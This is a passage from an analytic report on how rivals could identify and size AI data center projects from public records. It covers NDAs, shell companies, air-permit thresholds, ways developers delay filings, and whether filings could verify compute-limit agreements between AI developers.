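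One site can also have several code names. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, officials signed NDAs for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", both names for a campus now called Delta Forge 1, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

NDAs can make public records harder to get. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, NBC News, 2025) describes agreements that last for years after the first proposal. Many require the local government to release as little as the law allows and to notify the company of any records request, giving it a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". A rival that asks for the records may therefore alert the company it is investigating.

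The same article describes a land deal in Mason County, Kentucky. In March 2025, three men offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres on behalf of an unnamed "Fortune 100 company". If he had signed their NDA, he would have learned something about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not who was buying his farm. Eighteen of the 20 residents who received such offers agreed to sell if the project went ahead. The county's industrial development authority handles the deals, so the sellers don't know who the buyer is.

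Sometimes a builder negotiates for the future user. In Hermantown, Minnesota, the construction firm Mortenson represents what the city calls a Fortune 50 business, and the city won't say whether it knows which one. In other cases the developer has no tenant to name. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) describes most data center proposals in the state as speculative, with "no identified end user". When an application names no tenant, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer is hiding one or still looking for one.

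Secrecy claims protect power and water figures less reliably, because several organizations may hold the same information. Entergy redacted Hyperion's load in Louisiana, for example, but opponents' testimony still revealed some of the plans. Kentucky's records law exempts documents about a business's "prospective location" until its interest becomes public, and officials cited this exemption when they refused requests from a Mason County resident and from NBC. But records from the local power cooperative mentioned a new customer with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, so the public could learn the project's rough location, size and date while the county was still withholding the company's name.

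### How common the agreements are

Kainz reports the broadest review, in which NBC looked at more than 30 proposals in 14 states. For a majority of the proposals, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. The article doesn't give the exact share or explain how NBC chose the proposals. If reporters mostly looked at places where residents were already complaining, the review would overstate how common secrecy is.

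In Virginia, the researchers Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 cases, or 81%. Later accounts differ on what the 31 cases were. Michigan Public describes them as projects, but AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, which cites the researchers' own article, describes them as localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. If they are localities, the share of projects under an NDA could be well below 81%, because a county with dozens of data centers would count as a case with an NDA even if only one of them had an agreement. Bonds thinks the 81% figure is too low, because a local government may define NDAs in a way that lets it avoid disclosing one.

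The Minnesota Star Tribune asked every city in the state with a known data center proposal whether anyone in its government had signed an NDA. Eight of the 12 had. Surveying every such city avoids the problem of choosing cases, but the count relies on the cities' own answers and can't include proposals that are still secret. The share was similar in Wisconsin, where four of seven major projects were under NDAs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

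Type Investigations and the Gulf States Newsroom obtained state records showing that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024. No elected official had signed one in his predecessor's last four years. When Abigail Whittington of Shreveport heard rumors of a data center in November 2025, she asked her mayor and several state legislators. All had signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. On February 23, 2026, Landry announced a $12 billion Amazon project there.

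The Louisiana count includes agreements about a steel mill and a golf tournament, so it doesn't give a rate for data centers. It also omits some agreements that companies write themselves, such as the one Meta required of everyone in the Hyperion negotiations.

These studies suggest that officials sign NDAs for most large data centers in the states examined. Secrecy is so common that a rival can infer almost nothing from a missing name about which company is behind a site. Secrecy can also leave rivals with much less warning. For Delta Forge 1, officials signed the first NDAs in December 2024, the state announced the project in May 2026, and the first operations could begin in mid-2027. Someone who learned of the project from the announcement would have had about 13 months' notice instead of 30.

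### Why companies want secrecy

Anonymity can help a developer get better deals on land and subsidies, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Saving money on land is a weak reason for secrecy by itself at the largest sites. The offer to the Mason County farmer came to $40,000 an acre, and another family agreed to $60,000. If the project needed 3,000 acres at the higher price, the land would cost $180 million. A 2.2 GW data center would cost $66 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, so the land would be about 0.3% of the total. A developer may worry more that the owner of an essential parcel will refuse to sell or that another company will buy the site first.

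Subsidies are a better reason for secrecy. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, told Type Investigations that a company considering several states doesn't want any of them to know what the others are offering. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a nonprofit, objects that officials who can't compare offers have less power to negotiate. He traces the practice to Amazon's 2018 search for a second headquarters, when the company made every competing city and state sign an NDA. Some of the offers reached billions of dollars. Both accounts imply that the company knows every offer while each state knows only its own, which helps the company, but it's hard to see how the states benefit.

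Companies also want to hide their plans from competitors. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that companies need to protect innovations that give them an edge. Bourgeois adds that a company may not want rivals to know it is interested in a region. Garofalo thinks the real aim is to keep the public out until it is too late to object. A Mason County official partly supported this view when he told NBC that if he revealed what he knew, it would become "a huge mess" on Facebook, and that companies don't want to deal with that.

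Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, which is building Delta Forge 1, says an NDA helps keep officials who know about the project from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Applied Digital is publicly traded, and news of a $3.6 billion campus could move its share price. This argument is reasonable for a company of that size but weaker for Meta or Amazon, since one more site is much less likely to affect their share prices.

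Bourgeois says that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen", but some large projects have gone ahead without them. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, signed none for a $10 billion data center and posted the final contract online, along with its water and power agreements. When Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign one, the developer CloudHQ kept negotiating and won preliminary approval for 1.5 million square feet. *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, which Noël wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs from local governments.

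Secrecy can also hurt a project. Tucson's city council rejected "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion Amazon proposal, after residents complained about the secrecy and the site's likely use of water and power. One council member said she had never seen the city so united against anything, though the proposal might have failed even without the secrecy.

### Tracing an Ohio shell company to Meta

In November 2025 the city of Piqua, Ohio, approved a tax abatement for a 600-acre data center called "Project Klondike". The developer was J5 LLC, and an NDA kept city officials from saying who owned it. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* used corporate records to identify Meta as the likely owner. Hunterbrook says its affiliated investment fund had no position related to the story.

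J5 is a Delaware company that also registered in Ohio and Nevada. Delaware doesn't require companies like J5 to name their managers, but Nevada requires a list of them every year. J5's Nevada filing gave its address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters. The filing listed David Kling as manager, and a 2021 securities filing lists Kling as Facebook's deputy general counsel and secretary. Together, these entries come close to proving that Meta owned J5 when J5 made the Nevada filing. Meta could have sold the shell company since then, but Hunterbrook found other links between the two. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's questions.

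Pamela Gregorski, who works for a firm that sets up companies for clients, signed J5's registrations. Hunterbrook looked up all 78 companies that list her as an officer in OpenCorporates, a database of company records. It linked six of them to data centers. Four of the six were confirmed Meta companies, including Laidley LLC, Entergy's first customer at Hyperion. The other two were J5 and Hatchbo LLC.

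Gregorski's name alone would be a poor clue, since only 4 of the 78 companies (5%) were confirmed Meta data center companies. It means more on a data center project, because Meta owned all four whose owner was known. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count:

(4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 83%

That is a rough estimate of the chance that her next data center company also belongs to Meta. It is probably too high if reporters find Meta's shell companies more easily than those of other developers.

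This method leaves doubt about who is behind Hatchbo. In February 2026, Hatchbo agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment for ten years from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which also supplies xAI. Solaris's securities filing describes the customer only as an affiliate of a global technology company. Hatchbo registered in Arkansas that month, but the state's environment department told Hunterbrook that the company did not appear to have applied for any data center permits. Hunterbrook says nobody has confirmed that Meta is involved. Even so, a rival could learn the size of the order from Solaris's filing before there was any air permit to find.

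Hunterbrook also links Meta to DB Stu LLC, which has proposed a data center in Mount Orab, Ohio. Gregorski incorporated DB Stu on the same day that Balloonist LLC, a confirmed Meta subsidiary, was incorporated. DB Stu's Ohio filings list Toreak Acquisition Corp., which also appears in the papers of several Meta data center companies. DB Stu's NDA with local officials is almost identical to J5's.

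### How strong each clue is

| Clue | Strength | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Address at the parent's head office | Very strong | The record may be old |
| Manager who works for the parent | Strong | Someone else may have the same name |
| Intermediate company that recurs in one parent's papers | Fairly strong | It may also serve other owners |
| Signatory at a registration firm | Moderate for data centers | The firm has many clients |
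| Almost identical NDA | Moderate | Lawyers reuse templates |
| Same date of incorporation | Weak alone | One firm may create many companies in a day |
| Same builder or building design | Weak | Builders and developers serve several customers |
| Same registered agent | Very weak | Large agents serve thousands of companies |

A registered agent is the firm that receives legal papers for a company. Many unrelated companies use the same one, so a shared agent is useful mainly for deciding where to look next. A shared phone number or employee is much better evidence that two companies are connected. Such details linked the Abilene companies to one another and linked MZX Tech to xAI.

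Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. If Gregorski's firm also set up Balloonist, for example, the matching date adds little beyond her name on DB Stu's papers. Toreak's name is better evidence, and together with the NDA it makes Meta the most likely owner of DB Stu. That case is still weaker than the one for J5, which includes a headquarters address.

Records requests can be the most direct way to identify the company, because officials sometimes write its name down. NBC obtained a one-page county memo that identified Amazon Web Services as the company behind Project Blue, although someone had already leaked the name to a local news outlet. The Minnesota Star Tribune used public records to show that Hermantown's "Project Loon" was a data center, but in December 2025 the city still hadn't said whose it was.

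These methods work best for companies such as Meta that build for themselves. If a developer leases the site to someone else, tracing the shell company identifies only the developer, as it did with Crusoe at Abilene.

### New limits on secrecy

Few limits on data center NDAs have become law. On August 18, 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned NDAs on data center projects for all agencies under his control, effective immediately. The ban doesn't apply to landowners or to counties and cities, which decide most zoning cases. A broader bill to ban NDAs between data center developers and public officials never reached a final vote (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*).

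The same order requires the state's environment department to publish a map of proposed data centers with their current permits. The map should make sites easier to find, but Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes it as showing permitting information and doesn't mention owners.

Pennsylvania is also the only state here with a rule that might expose a tenant. Its 2026 budget law requires data centers that use more than 10 MW to report their energy and water use. Environmentalists said the requirement was not substantive (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched*). But the governor's order requires each report to name the parent of the company that runs the data center "or utilizes at least 50% of the facility's capacity".

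Because of the word "or", a developer that runs a site where one AI company uses 90% of the capacity might argue that naming its own parent is enough. If three tenants use a third each, none reaches 50%. The first reports are due on July 1, 2027, and only from sites already operating, so they can't serve as early warning. They could still help a rival check a promise about size, because they must include monthly energy use and average hourly use at peak load, but the order doesn't say that the state will publish them.

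Pima County, Arizona, changed its policy after the dispute over Project Blue. All NDAs now expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose the details during what the AI Now Institute calls a "sunshine period". The vote normally comes before construction, so if the county knew the company's name, a rival would learn it well before any chips arrived. Big Rapids Township in Michigan goes further and forbids its officials and employees to sign NDAs on matters of public interest.

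Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed bans, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure by August 21, 2026 (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Florida lawmakers removed a ban from their bill under pressure from business lobbyists, the Miami Herald reported. The law they passed lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year (Route Fifty, *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, 2026).

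New Jersey's bill is among the broadest. It would forbid secrecy agreements with land sellers as well as officials, and bar authorities from approving a project whose developer broke the rule. The state Senate passed it on October 29, 2026, but it was not yet law, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). A draft in North Dakota would let agencies revoke a permit if they later discovered an NDA, News From The States reported. Wisconsin's bill has a large exception for agreements whose sole purpose is to protect a trade secret, according to BillTrack50. A developer could try to use it to keep power and water figures secret.

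A ban failed in the Minnesota Senate in 2025 on a 32–32 vote. A narrower bill reached the House floor in March 2026, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*, but it was not among the measures Miller identified as passed by August.

Even a complete ban on NDAs would reveal only what officials know. The city administrator of Pine Island, Minnesota, said the developer there could not discuss the possible user without an NDA. If developers respond to a ban by telling officials less, records requests will also reveal less. Noël proposes requiring developers to publicly name a data center's owner or operator, or to name one as soon as possible if they began building before they had one. That would help a rival more than a ban on NDAs would, although the owner or operator may not be the company that uses the chips.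 Texas officials auditing the grid queue can already ask for the contract with the final customer, but they don't plan to publish it.

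## How developers avoid or postpone a filing

Shell companies and secrecy agreements keep a company's name out of a filing. Developers can also use procedures that reduce the detail in a filing, delay it or make it unnecessary. The best-known example is xAI's use of turbines without air permits in Memphis and Southaven, which is still in dispute. Most of the other methods are lawful, and developers seem to use them mainly to save time.

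### Two gas plants just under 250 tons

Project Jupiter is the Stargate campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. In September 2025 its developers indicated to Doña Ana County that an on-site power plant would produce 700 to 900 MW at first and up to 1 GW later. Two months later Acoma LLC, an affiliate of the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets, applied for air permits for two gas plants totaling more than 2.8 GW, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. The air permit applications therefore indicated the site's size much better than the figures the county had when it approved $165 billion in bonds.

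Acoma asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for two plants. Either plant would have been a major source at 250 tons, and the two together would have been far above that. In its application for the East plant, Acoma (2025) wrote that major-source permitting did not apply.

The state objected to the narrow margin. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025) calls a limit of 249.97 tons a year "not practically enforceable" and tells Acoma to propose a lower one or apply as a major source. The margin was 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds. By Acoma's figures, the West plant could emit up to 388 tons a year without a limit, and at that rate it would emit 60 pounds in about 40 minutes. Acoma lowered both limits to 245 tons. The department then classed each plant as a minor source and announced plans to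 issue the permits by April 22, 2026.

The department did not object to the division into two plants. It treated them as separate sources because their parcels of land don't touch, although both would power the same campus. Federal rules count plants as one source if they belong to the same industry, are under common control and stand on contiguous or adjacent land, but don't define "adjacent". BorderPlex says the data center buildings had to be close together, which left room for power plants only at two places about 1.25 miles apart. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, argues in Microgrid Knowledge's *Gas-Fired Microgrid for Project Jupiter Data Center Campus Draws Ire of Environmentalists* that a small gap between two plants with the same owner shouldn't matter. He told the Albuquerque Journal that dividing projects this way was common in Texas.

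Whatever the motive, the split could save time. New Mexico gives the department 90 days to decide on a minor permit of this type and 180 days on a major one. A minor source also avoids the requirement to use the best available control technology. The developers dropped the turbines before the state decided on the permits, so the legality of the split remained in dispute.

Dividing the project also created a second public file. Both files name the same company and contact person, and the department's letter about each plant mentions the other. A rival who looked only at the East plant would have missed about 40% of the capacity.

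The New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that Acoma had redacted large parts of the applications, according to Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter* (2025). The state's public notices still give turbine models and ratings. The main models in the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026), for the East plant, and its *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit*, for the West plant, add up as follows:

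7 × 244.5 MW + 34 × 32.9 MW ≈ 2,830 MW

That matches the 41 turbines and 2.8 GW reported in the press. But the notices also list two larger turbines for the East plant and 20 smaller ones for the West, which would bring the total to 4,070 MW. The extra turbines are probably alternatives, since a letter about the East plant from the New Mexico Environment Department (2025) refers to two "configurations". The coordinates also need checking, because the latitude in the West notice, 31.3233, is more than 30 miles south of the site, in Mexico. It is probably a typing error for 31.8233.

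### A less informative application for fuel cells

The two applications drew about 7,155 public comments (Hollenberg, 2026, *Request for Public Hearing Determination for Air Quality Permit Applications*). One came from Oracle (2026), which urged approval and called itself the campus's "proud tenant". A company that strongly wants a permit may thus put its own name in a file that its landlord's affiliate opened. In March the state agreed to hold a hearing and postponed its decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*).

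On April 27 Oracle and BorderPlex announced that they would build a single fuel-cell plant instead (Bowling, 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*). The new applicant is Yucca Growth Infrastructure, LLC. Someone who searched only for Acoma would miss its application, but the application has the same Austin office suite and the same coordinates as the one for the East plant.

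Nathan Blackwood, a member of the public, attached the official notice for the fuel cells to his comment opposing them. It gives neither the number of fuel cells nor their capacity. It estimates nitrogen oxides at 37.2 tons a year, 92% less than the 490 tons for the two gas plants, so a reader who judged the site by its pollution would think that it had shrunk enormously. For greenhouse gases the notice gives only "more than 75,000 tons", but Bowling found a figure of 10 million tons in a newspaper notice. Fuel cells of this type emit roughly 0.34 to 0.42 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At the higher rate, running all year:

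10,000,000 ÷ (8,760 × 0.42) ≈ 2,700 MW

The lower rate gives about 3,400 MW, so the planned capacity had probably changed little. The companies said they switched because of water use and air quality, and the loss of detail looks like a side effect.

The permit was still unresolved that autumn. New Mexico's Supreme Court had paused the case. It refused to let part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request to partially resume air*), then lifted the pause on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In November the state and the developers asked to delay the hearing, while finished buildings on the campus had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*).

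### Power plants that bypass the grid queue

A cluster that runs entirely on its own power plant doesn't need a large-load request. Outsiders lose little information as a result in a state such as Texas, where they can rarely read those requests. They may learn more, because the plant needs an air permit, a gas supply and, in some states, approval from a power-siting board.

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is an example. In June 2025 the Ohio Power Siting Board approved Socrates South, a 200 MW gas plant with no grid connection. The applicant was Will-Power OH, LLC, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams. The public record named the user as Sidecat, LLC, a Meta affiliate with a 740-acre campus in New Albany (Gas Processing News, *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant*, 2025). The board approved a second 200 MW plant, Socrates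 North, that September (Ohio Power Siting Board, *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025).

Meta's arrangement is lawful, and the most likely motive is speed. Williams' *Socrates North Fact Sheet* (2025) schedules about 18 months from application to operation for the South plant and 15 for the North, with both due in the third quarter of 2026. A company trying to hide the plants would be unlikely to publish that schedule. Drone videos of Prometheus suggest it was fairly accurate.

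Searching for the supplier's name leads to more sites. The table lists five plants that Will-Power has proposed in Ohio.

| Plant | Capacity | Planned operation | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South, New Albany | 200 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Meta |
| Socrates North, New Albany | 200 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Meta |
| Bowling Green | 350 MW | July to October 2027 | Meta |
| Neo, Jersey Township | 500 MW | Second quarter of 2028 | Not confirmed |
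| Another plant in New Albany | 250 MW | Third quarter of 2028 | Not confirmed |

The Bowling Green figures come from Marcellus Drilling News' *Will-Power 3rd OH Facebook Gas-Fired Plant Begins Const. Any Time*. New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project* describes the letter that made Neo public, which told the board that an application was coming. The letter gave about two years' notice of first power. Will-Power's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* gives similar notice of the 250 MW plant. A rival might guess that Meta will use these two projects as well, but couldn't be sure, because a supplier can have several customers.

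A rival who doesn't know the supplier can start from the state's own list. *PUCO Chair French Senate Energy Presentation*, by the chair of Ohio's utility commission, gives case numbers for most of the gas projects before the siting board. The two Socrates plants are 25-185 and 25-188, close enough that someone who looked up one might well notice the other. Unlike the New Mexico notice, the list also directly states the capacity of a fuel-cell plant, 73 MW.

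Gas pipelines also create records. The Socrates project needs a roughly 20-mile pipeline to reach two interstate lines, according to S&P Global. A new pipeline of that length usually requires agreements with many landowners and permits for road and stream crossings.

The capacity of an on-site plant is still a poor estimate of a cluster's size. The two Socrates plants can supply 400 MW, less than half of the facility power that Epoch AI estimated for Prometheus at the end of November 2026. Capacity can also overstate a cluster's size, because a plant without a grid connection needs spare turbines. If Jupiter's West plant had polluted as much as Acoma assumed, it could have averaged at most 63% of capacity over a year within its annual limit of 245 tons.

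### Old factories, old permits and rented buildings

A company that buys an empty factory or warehouse usually gets industrial zoning, a finished shell and some grid power with it, so it can skip rezoning and the permits for a new shell. xAI did this for both of its Memphis clusters. The deed, the permits for interior work and any new cooling equipment outside still reveal the site. A factory rarely draws hundreds of megawatts, so a large cluster in one soon needs more power, which requires another filing.

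Cryptocurrency mines are useful to AI developers because some already draw hundreds of megawatts. In June 2024 the bitcoin miner Core Scientific announced long-term contracts to refit existing sites for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Texas's Senate Bill 6 covers new or expanded connections, so a mine that switches to AI chips without drawing more power may not need a new large-load request. But an application for dozens of diesel engines at an existing mine is a good sign that the owner is converting it, because miners can switch off during a power cut and most have no reason to buy backup generators. Many miners are also listed companies that have to tell investors about large contracts.

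Developers can also expand under old permits. If a permit covers 60 generators and the owner has installed 30, the other 30 need no new application. Developers filed 19 applications in Virginia before the stricter rules of July 2026, and any permits granted could cover engines that arrive much later. A federal major-source permit normally lapses if construction doesn't start within 18 months, which limits how long a developer can wait. A rival should count everything an old permit allows, including equipment that isn't visible yet.

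Renting is the simplest way for an AI company to avoid filing anything itself. The landlord holds the permits, which still show the site and often its size but may not change when the tenant does. An AI company could also rent a little space in many buildings, which would be very hard to trace. This would work better for running models for customers than for training a large one, because training works best when fast connections link all the chips.

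### Building before the air permit

The existing federal rule forbids developers from doing certain permanent work on an emissions unit, such as laying foundations and underground pipes, before they have a major-source permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). The EPA's September 2025 guidance, which lets developers put up a building shell before they have the permit, also allows cement pads, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Clarifies Its Interpretation of What Constitutes “Begin Actual Construction”*.

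The rule that the EPA proposed in May 2026 would add the distinction between a source of pollution and "non-emitting components or structures" to its regulations (Roth and Fisher, 2026, *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying “Begin Actual Construction” under Clean Air Act*). The requirements for the polluting equipment would stay the same, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). Developers would therefore still file an application, but they could do so much later in the project.

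Suppose that a permit takes nine months, the building 12 and the installation of turbines another four. If the developer has to wait for the permit before building, it must apply at least 25 months before first power:

9 + 12 + 4 = 25 months

If a developer needs the air permit only when the turbines arrive, it can apply 13 months before first power, when construction is already under way. A rival would then get three months more warning from satellite images than from the permit file.

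Most data centers need only minor permits, so state rules may matter more. In January 2026 Virginia's regulator issued guidance that lets developers start on buildings before they have a minor permit, including one for backup generators, according to Truthout's *Trump's EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*. New Mexico still forbids any construction of a polluting source before the permit is issued. The developers of Project Jupiter nevertheless finished data center buildings there while the application for the power plant was pending, so the federal changes may make less difference where the power plant is separate from the data center.

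Developers who rely on the EPA's guidance are probably acting lawfully. But the Clean Air Act forbids constructing a major facility without a permit, and a court could decide that the building is part of the facility.

### Fast tracks and federal land

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, including those that add more than 100 MW of load, and to offer federal land for them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The order affects federal environmental reviews, which most data centers on private land don't need. It matters more for a project such as Jupiter, which depends on a gas pipeline that needs federal approval.

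A developer that builds on federal land may not need a county rezoning, and there may be no new deed because it leases the land instead of buying it. It still needs an air permit, because the Clean Air Act also applies on federal land. The agency that owns the land usually invites bids in public, which reveals the location before the agency chooses a developer.

Ohio has its own fast track, with a 90-day decision for some power plants. Will-Power's 250 MW plant has a fast-track case number. The shorter procedure leaves opponents less time, but a rival can still see the notice about two years before the plant is due to start running.

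The table gives the latest known status of each change as of early December 2026.

| Change | Effect on outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EPA guidance on early construction, September 2025 | Air permit may come after the building | Issued |
| Virginia guidance, January 2026 | The same, for backup generators | Issued |
| EPA rule on early construction, May 2026 | Would make the federal change firmer | Proposed; comments closed June 29 |
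| EPA guidance on operating permits, May 2026 | Less time between draft and final permit | Issued |
| EPA rule on notice for minor permits, July 2026 | States could drop public notice | EPA was finalizing it in late August |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Would change federal permitting | Still a bill in mid-October |

Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the June deadline for comments. The change to operating permits lets the EPA review a draft while the public comments on it, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) discusses the bill using Project Jupiter as an example.

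### Records that still expose the site

Few of these methods remove every record. The table matches each missing or late record to those that remain.

| Missing or late record | Reason | Legal position | What still exposes the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major-source air application | Limit just below the threshold | Lawful if the limit is enforceable | Minor permit, with location and turbine models |
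| Single application for the whole site | Two plants filed separately | Disputed | Both applications, with a shared owner or address |
| Air permit for turbines | Owner calls them temporary | Disputed in court | Thermal images, emails with the regulator |
| Large-load request | On-site power | Lawful | Siting case, air permit, gas pipeline |
| Rezoning and shell permits | Reused factory or warehouse | Lawful | Deed, interior permits, new cooling equipment |
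| New grid request | Reused cryptocurrency mine | Lawful within the approved load | Generator permits, reports to investors |
| Permit for an expansion | Unused room in an old permit | Lawful within its limits | The old permit, recent satellite images |
| Any filing by the AI company | Rented building | Lawful | Landlord's permits, reports from lenders |
| Air permit before construction | Early-construction rules | Lawful under current guidance | Satellite images, building and stormwater permits |
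| County zoning case | Federal land | Generally lawful | Agency's call for bids, air permit |
| Water permits | Construction started first, at xAI's third data center | Alleged violation | Disclosure to investors, state enforcement file |

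## What filings can prove between rival developers

Most ways of avoiding a filing leave some other record of the site, so rival developers might be able to use public records to check promises they make to one another. Suppose several AI companies each agree to run no cluster above a certain size. The argument that filings could expose a cheat has five premises:

1. A large cluster needs a lot of power.
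2. A developer can't get that much power without filing something.
3. Outsiders can read the filings.
4. Outsiders can tie the filings to a particular developer.
5. They can do so early enough to act.

All five conditions must hold for outsiders to catch a cluster in time. If each held for 90% of clusters, independently of the others, outsiders would catch 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of them. A company that needed three secret clusters to cheat would then have a 0.41³ ≈ 7% chance of hiding all three. But a company that had found one good way to hide a site would probably use it for all three, so its chance would be higher.

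### How much power a cluster needs

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep requesting more power.

The premise is weaker for a fixed amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW. They also cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Three years later, the same computing would need only:

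130 MW ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 32 MW

At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Nvidia's Rubin chips at Stargate Shackelford, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 39 MW of IT power. As chips become more efficient, a limit in megawatts stays easy to check but permits more computing every year. A limit in H100-equivalents keeps permitting the same amount of computing, but the sites that break it get smaller and harder to find.

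A developer could also divide a cluster among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 US homes, which is too little to stand out. They expect such distributed training to become practical. They think a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford it, even if it cost 30% more. They therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centers.

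Splitting 100,000 chips among 20 buildings would be harder for a company than for a government. The company would need fast connections between the buildings, and each landlord and supplier would be another possible leak. Developers could also promise to limit their total computing capacity instead of the size of each site. Filings would be a poor way to check that total because a 6 MW site looks much like any other mid-sized commercial customer, so chip sales would be better evidence.

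### Power that needs no new filing

In the United States a developer that wants hundreds of additional megawatts almost always has to file something, even if the filing comes late, as it did with xAI's turbines. It may not have to if it takes over power that somebody else already has permission to use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and the Blackwell chips used at Abilene, an average mine could hold:

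75 MW ÷ 1.4 × 1,237 ≈ 66,000 H100-equivalents

A rival could check all 137 sites with satellite images several times a year, and AI chips would usually need new cooling equipment.

Governments are a more serious problem for the premise because they can classify a project or exempt it from their own permit rules. They may also have power sources that no company has. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and they think a state could secretly power a distributed training run. So it's reasonable to expect filings from a company whose regulators don't want to help it cheat, but not from a government or a company working with one.

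### Public access in four places

Outsiders' access to the filings depends heavily on the country and, within the United States, also on the state and the type of record. A rival can usually find an air permit, for example, but not a large-load request.

Planning records in England and Wales are more uniform. The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 requires each local planning authority to keep a public register of applications, and most put the documents online. An application includes site drawings and, for a large project, often an environmental statement that describes the generators. The applicant must certify that it owns the land or has notified the owner. UK companies generally have to name whoever controls them in a free public register, which makes a UK shell company easier to trace than a Delaware one, but the register doesn't identify a tenant.

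The European Union collects the data on individual sites that a rival would most want. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power must report their installed IT power, floor area and energy use every year. That is one twentieth of 10 MW, so even the small sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would have to report. But under the 2024 regulation, the Commission and national governments must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals. The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. Even with full access, a rival would get little early warning, because each report covers the previous year. National building and environmental permits may come earlier, but public access to them varies.

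China publishes less about equipment, as Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies mainly on satellite images, estimates of Huawei's chip sales and the company's own documents. Cottier and Bye left out one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They used the cooling equipment to estimate 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings. Colored "ghosts" around the fans in some images showed that the fans were turning, and water vapor above a cooling tower was another sign of use.

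The estimate for the three operating buildings is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If Huawei declared 50,000 or 120,000, an outsider with only this evidence couldn't show that the figure was wrong.

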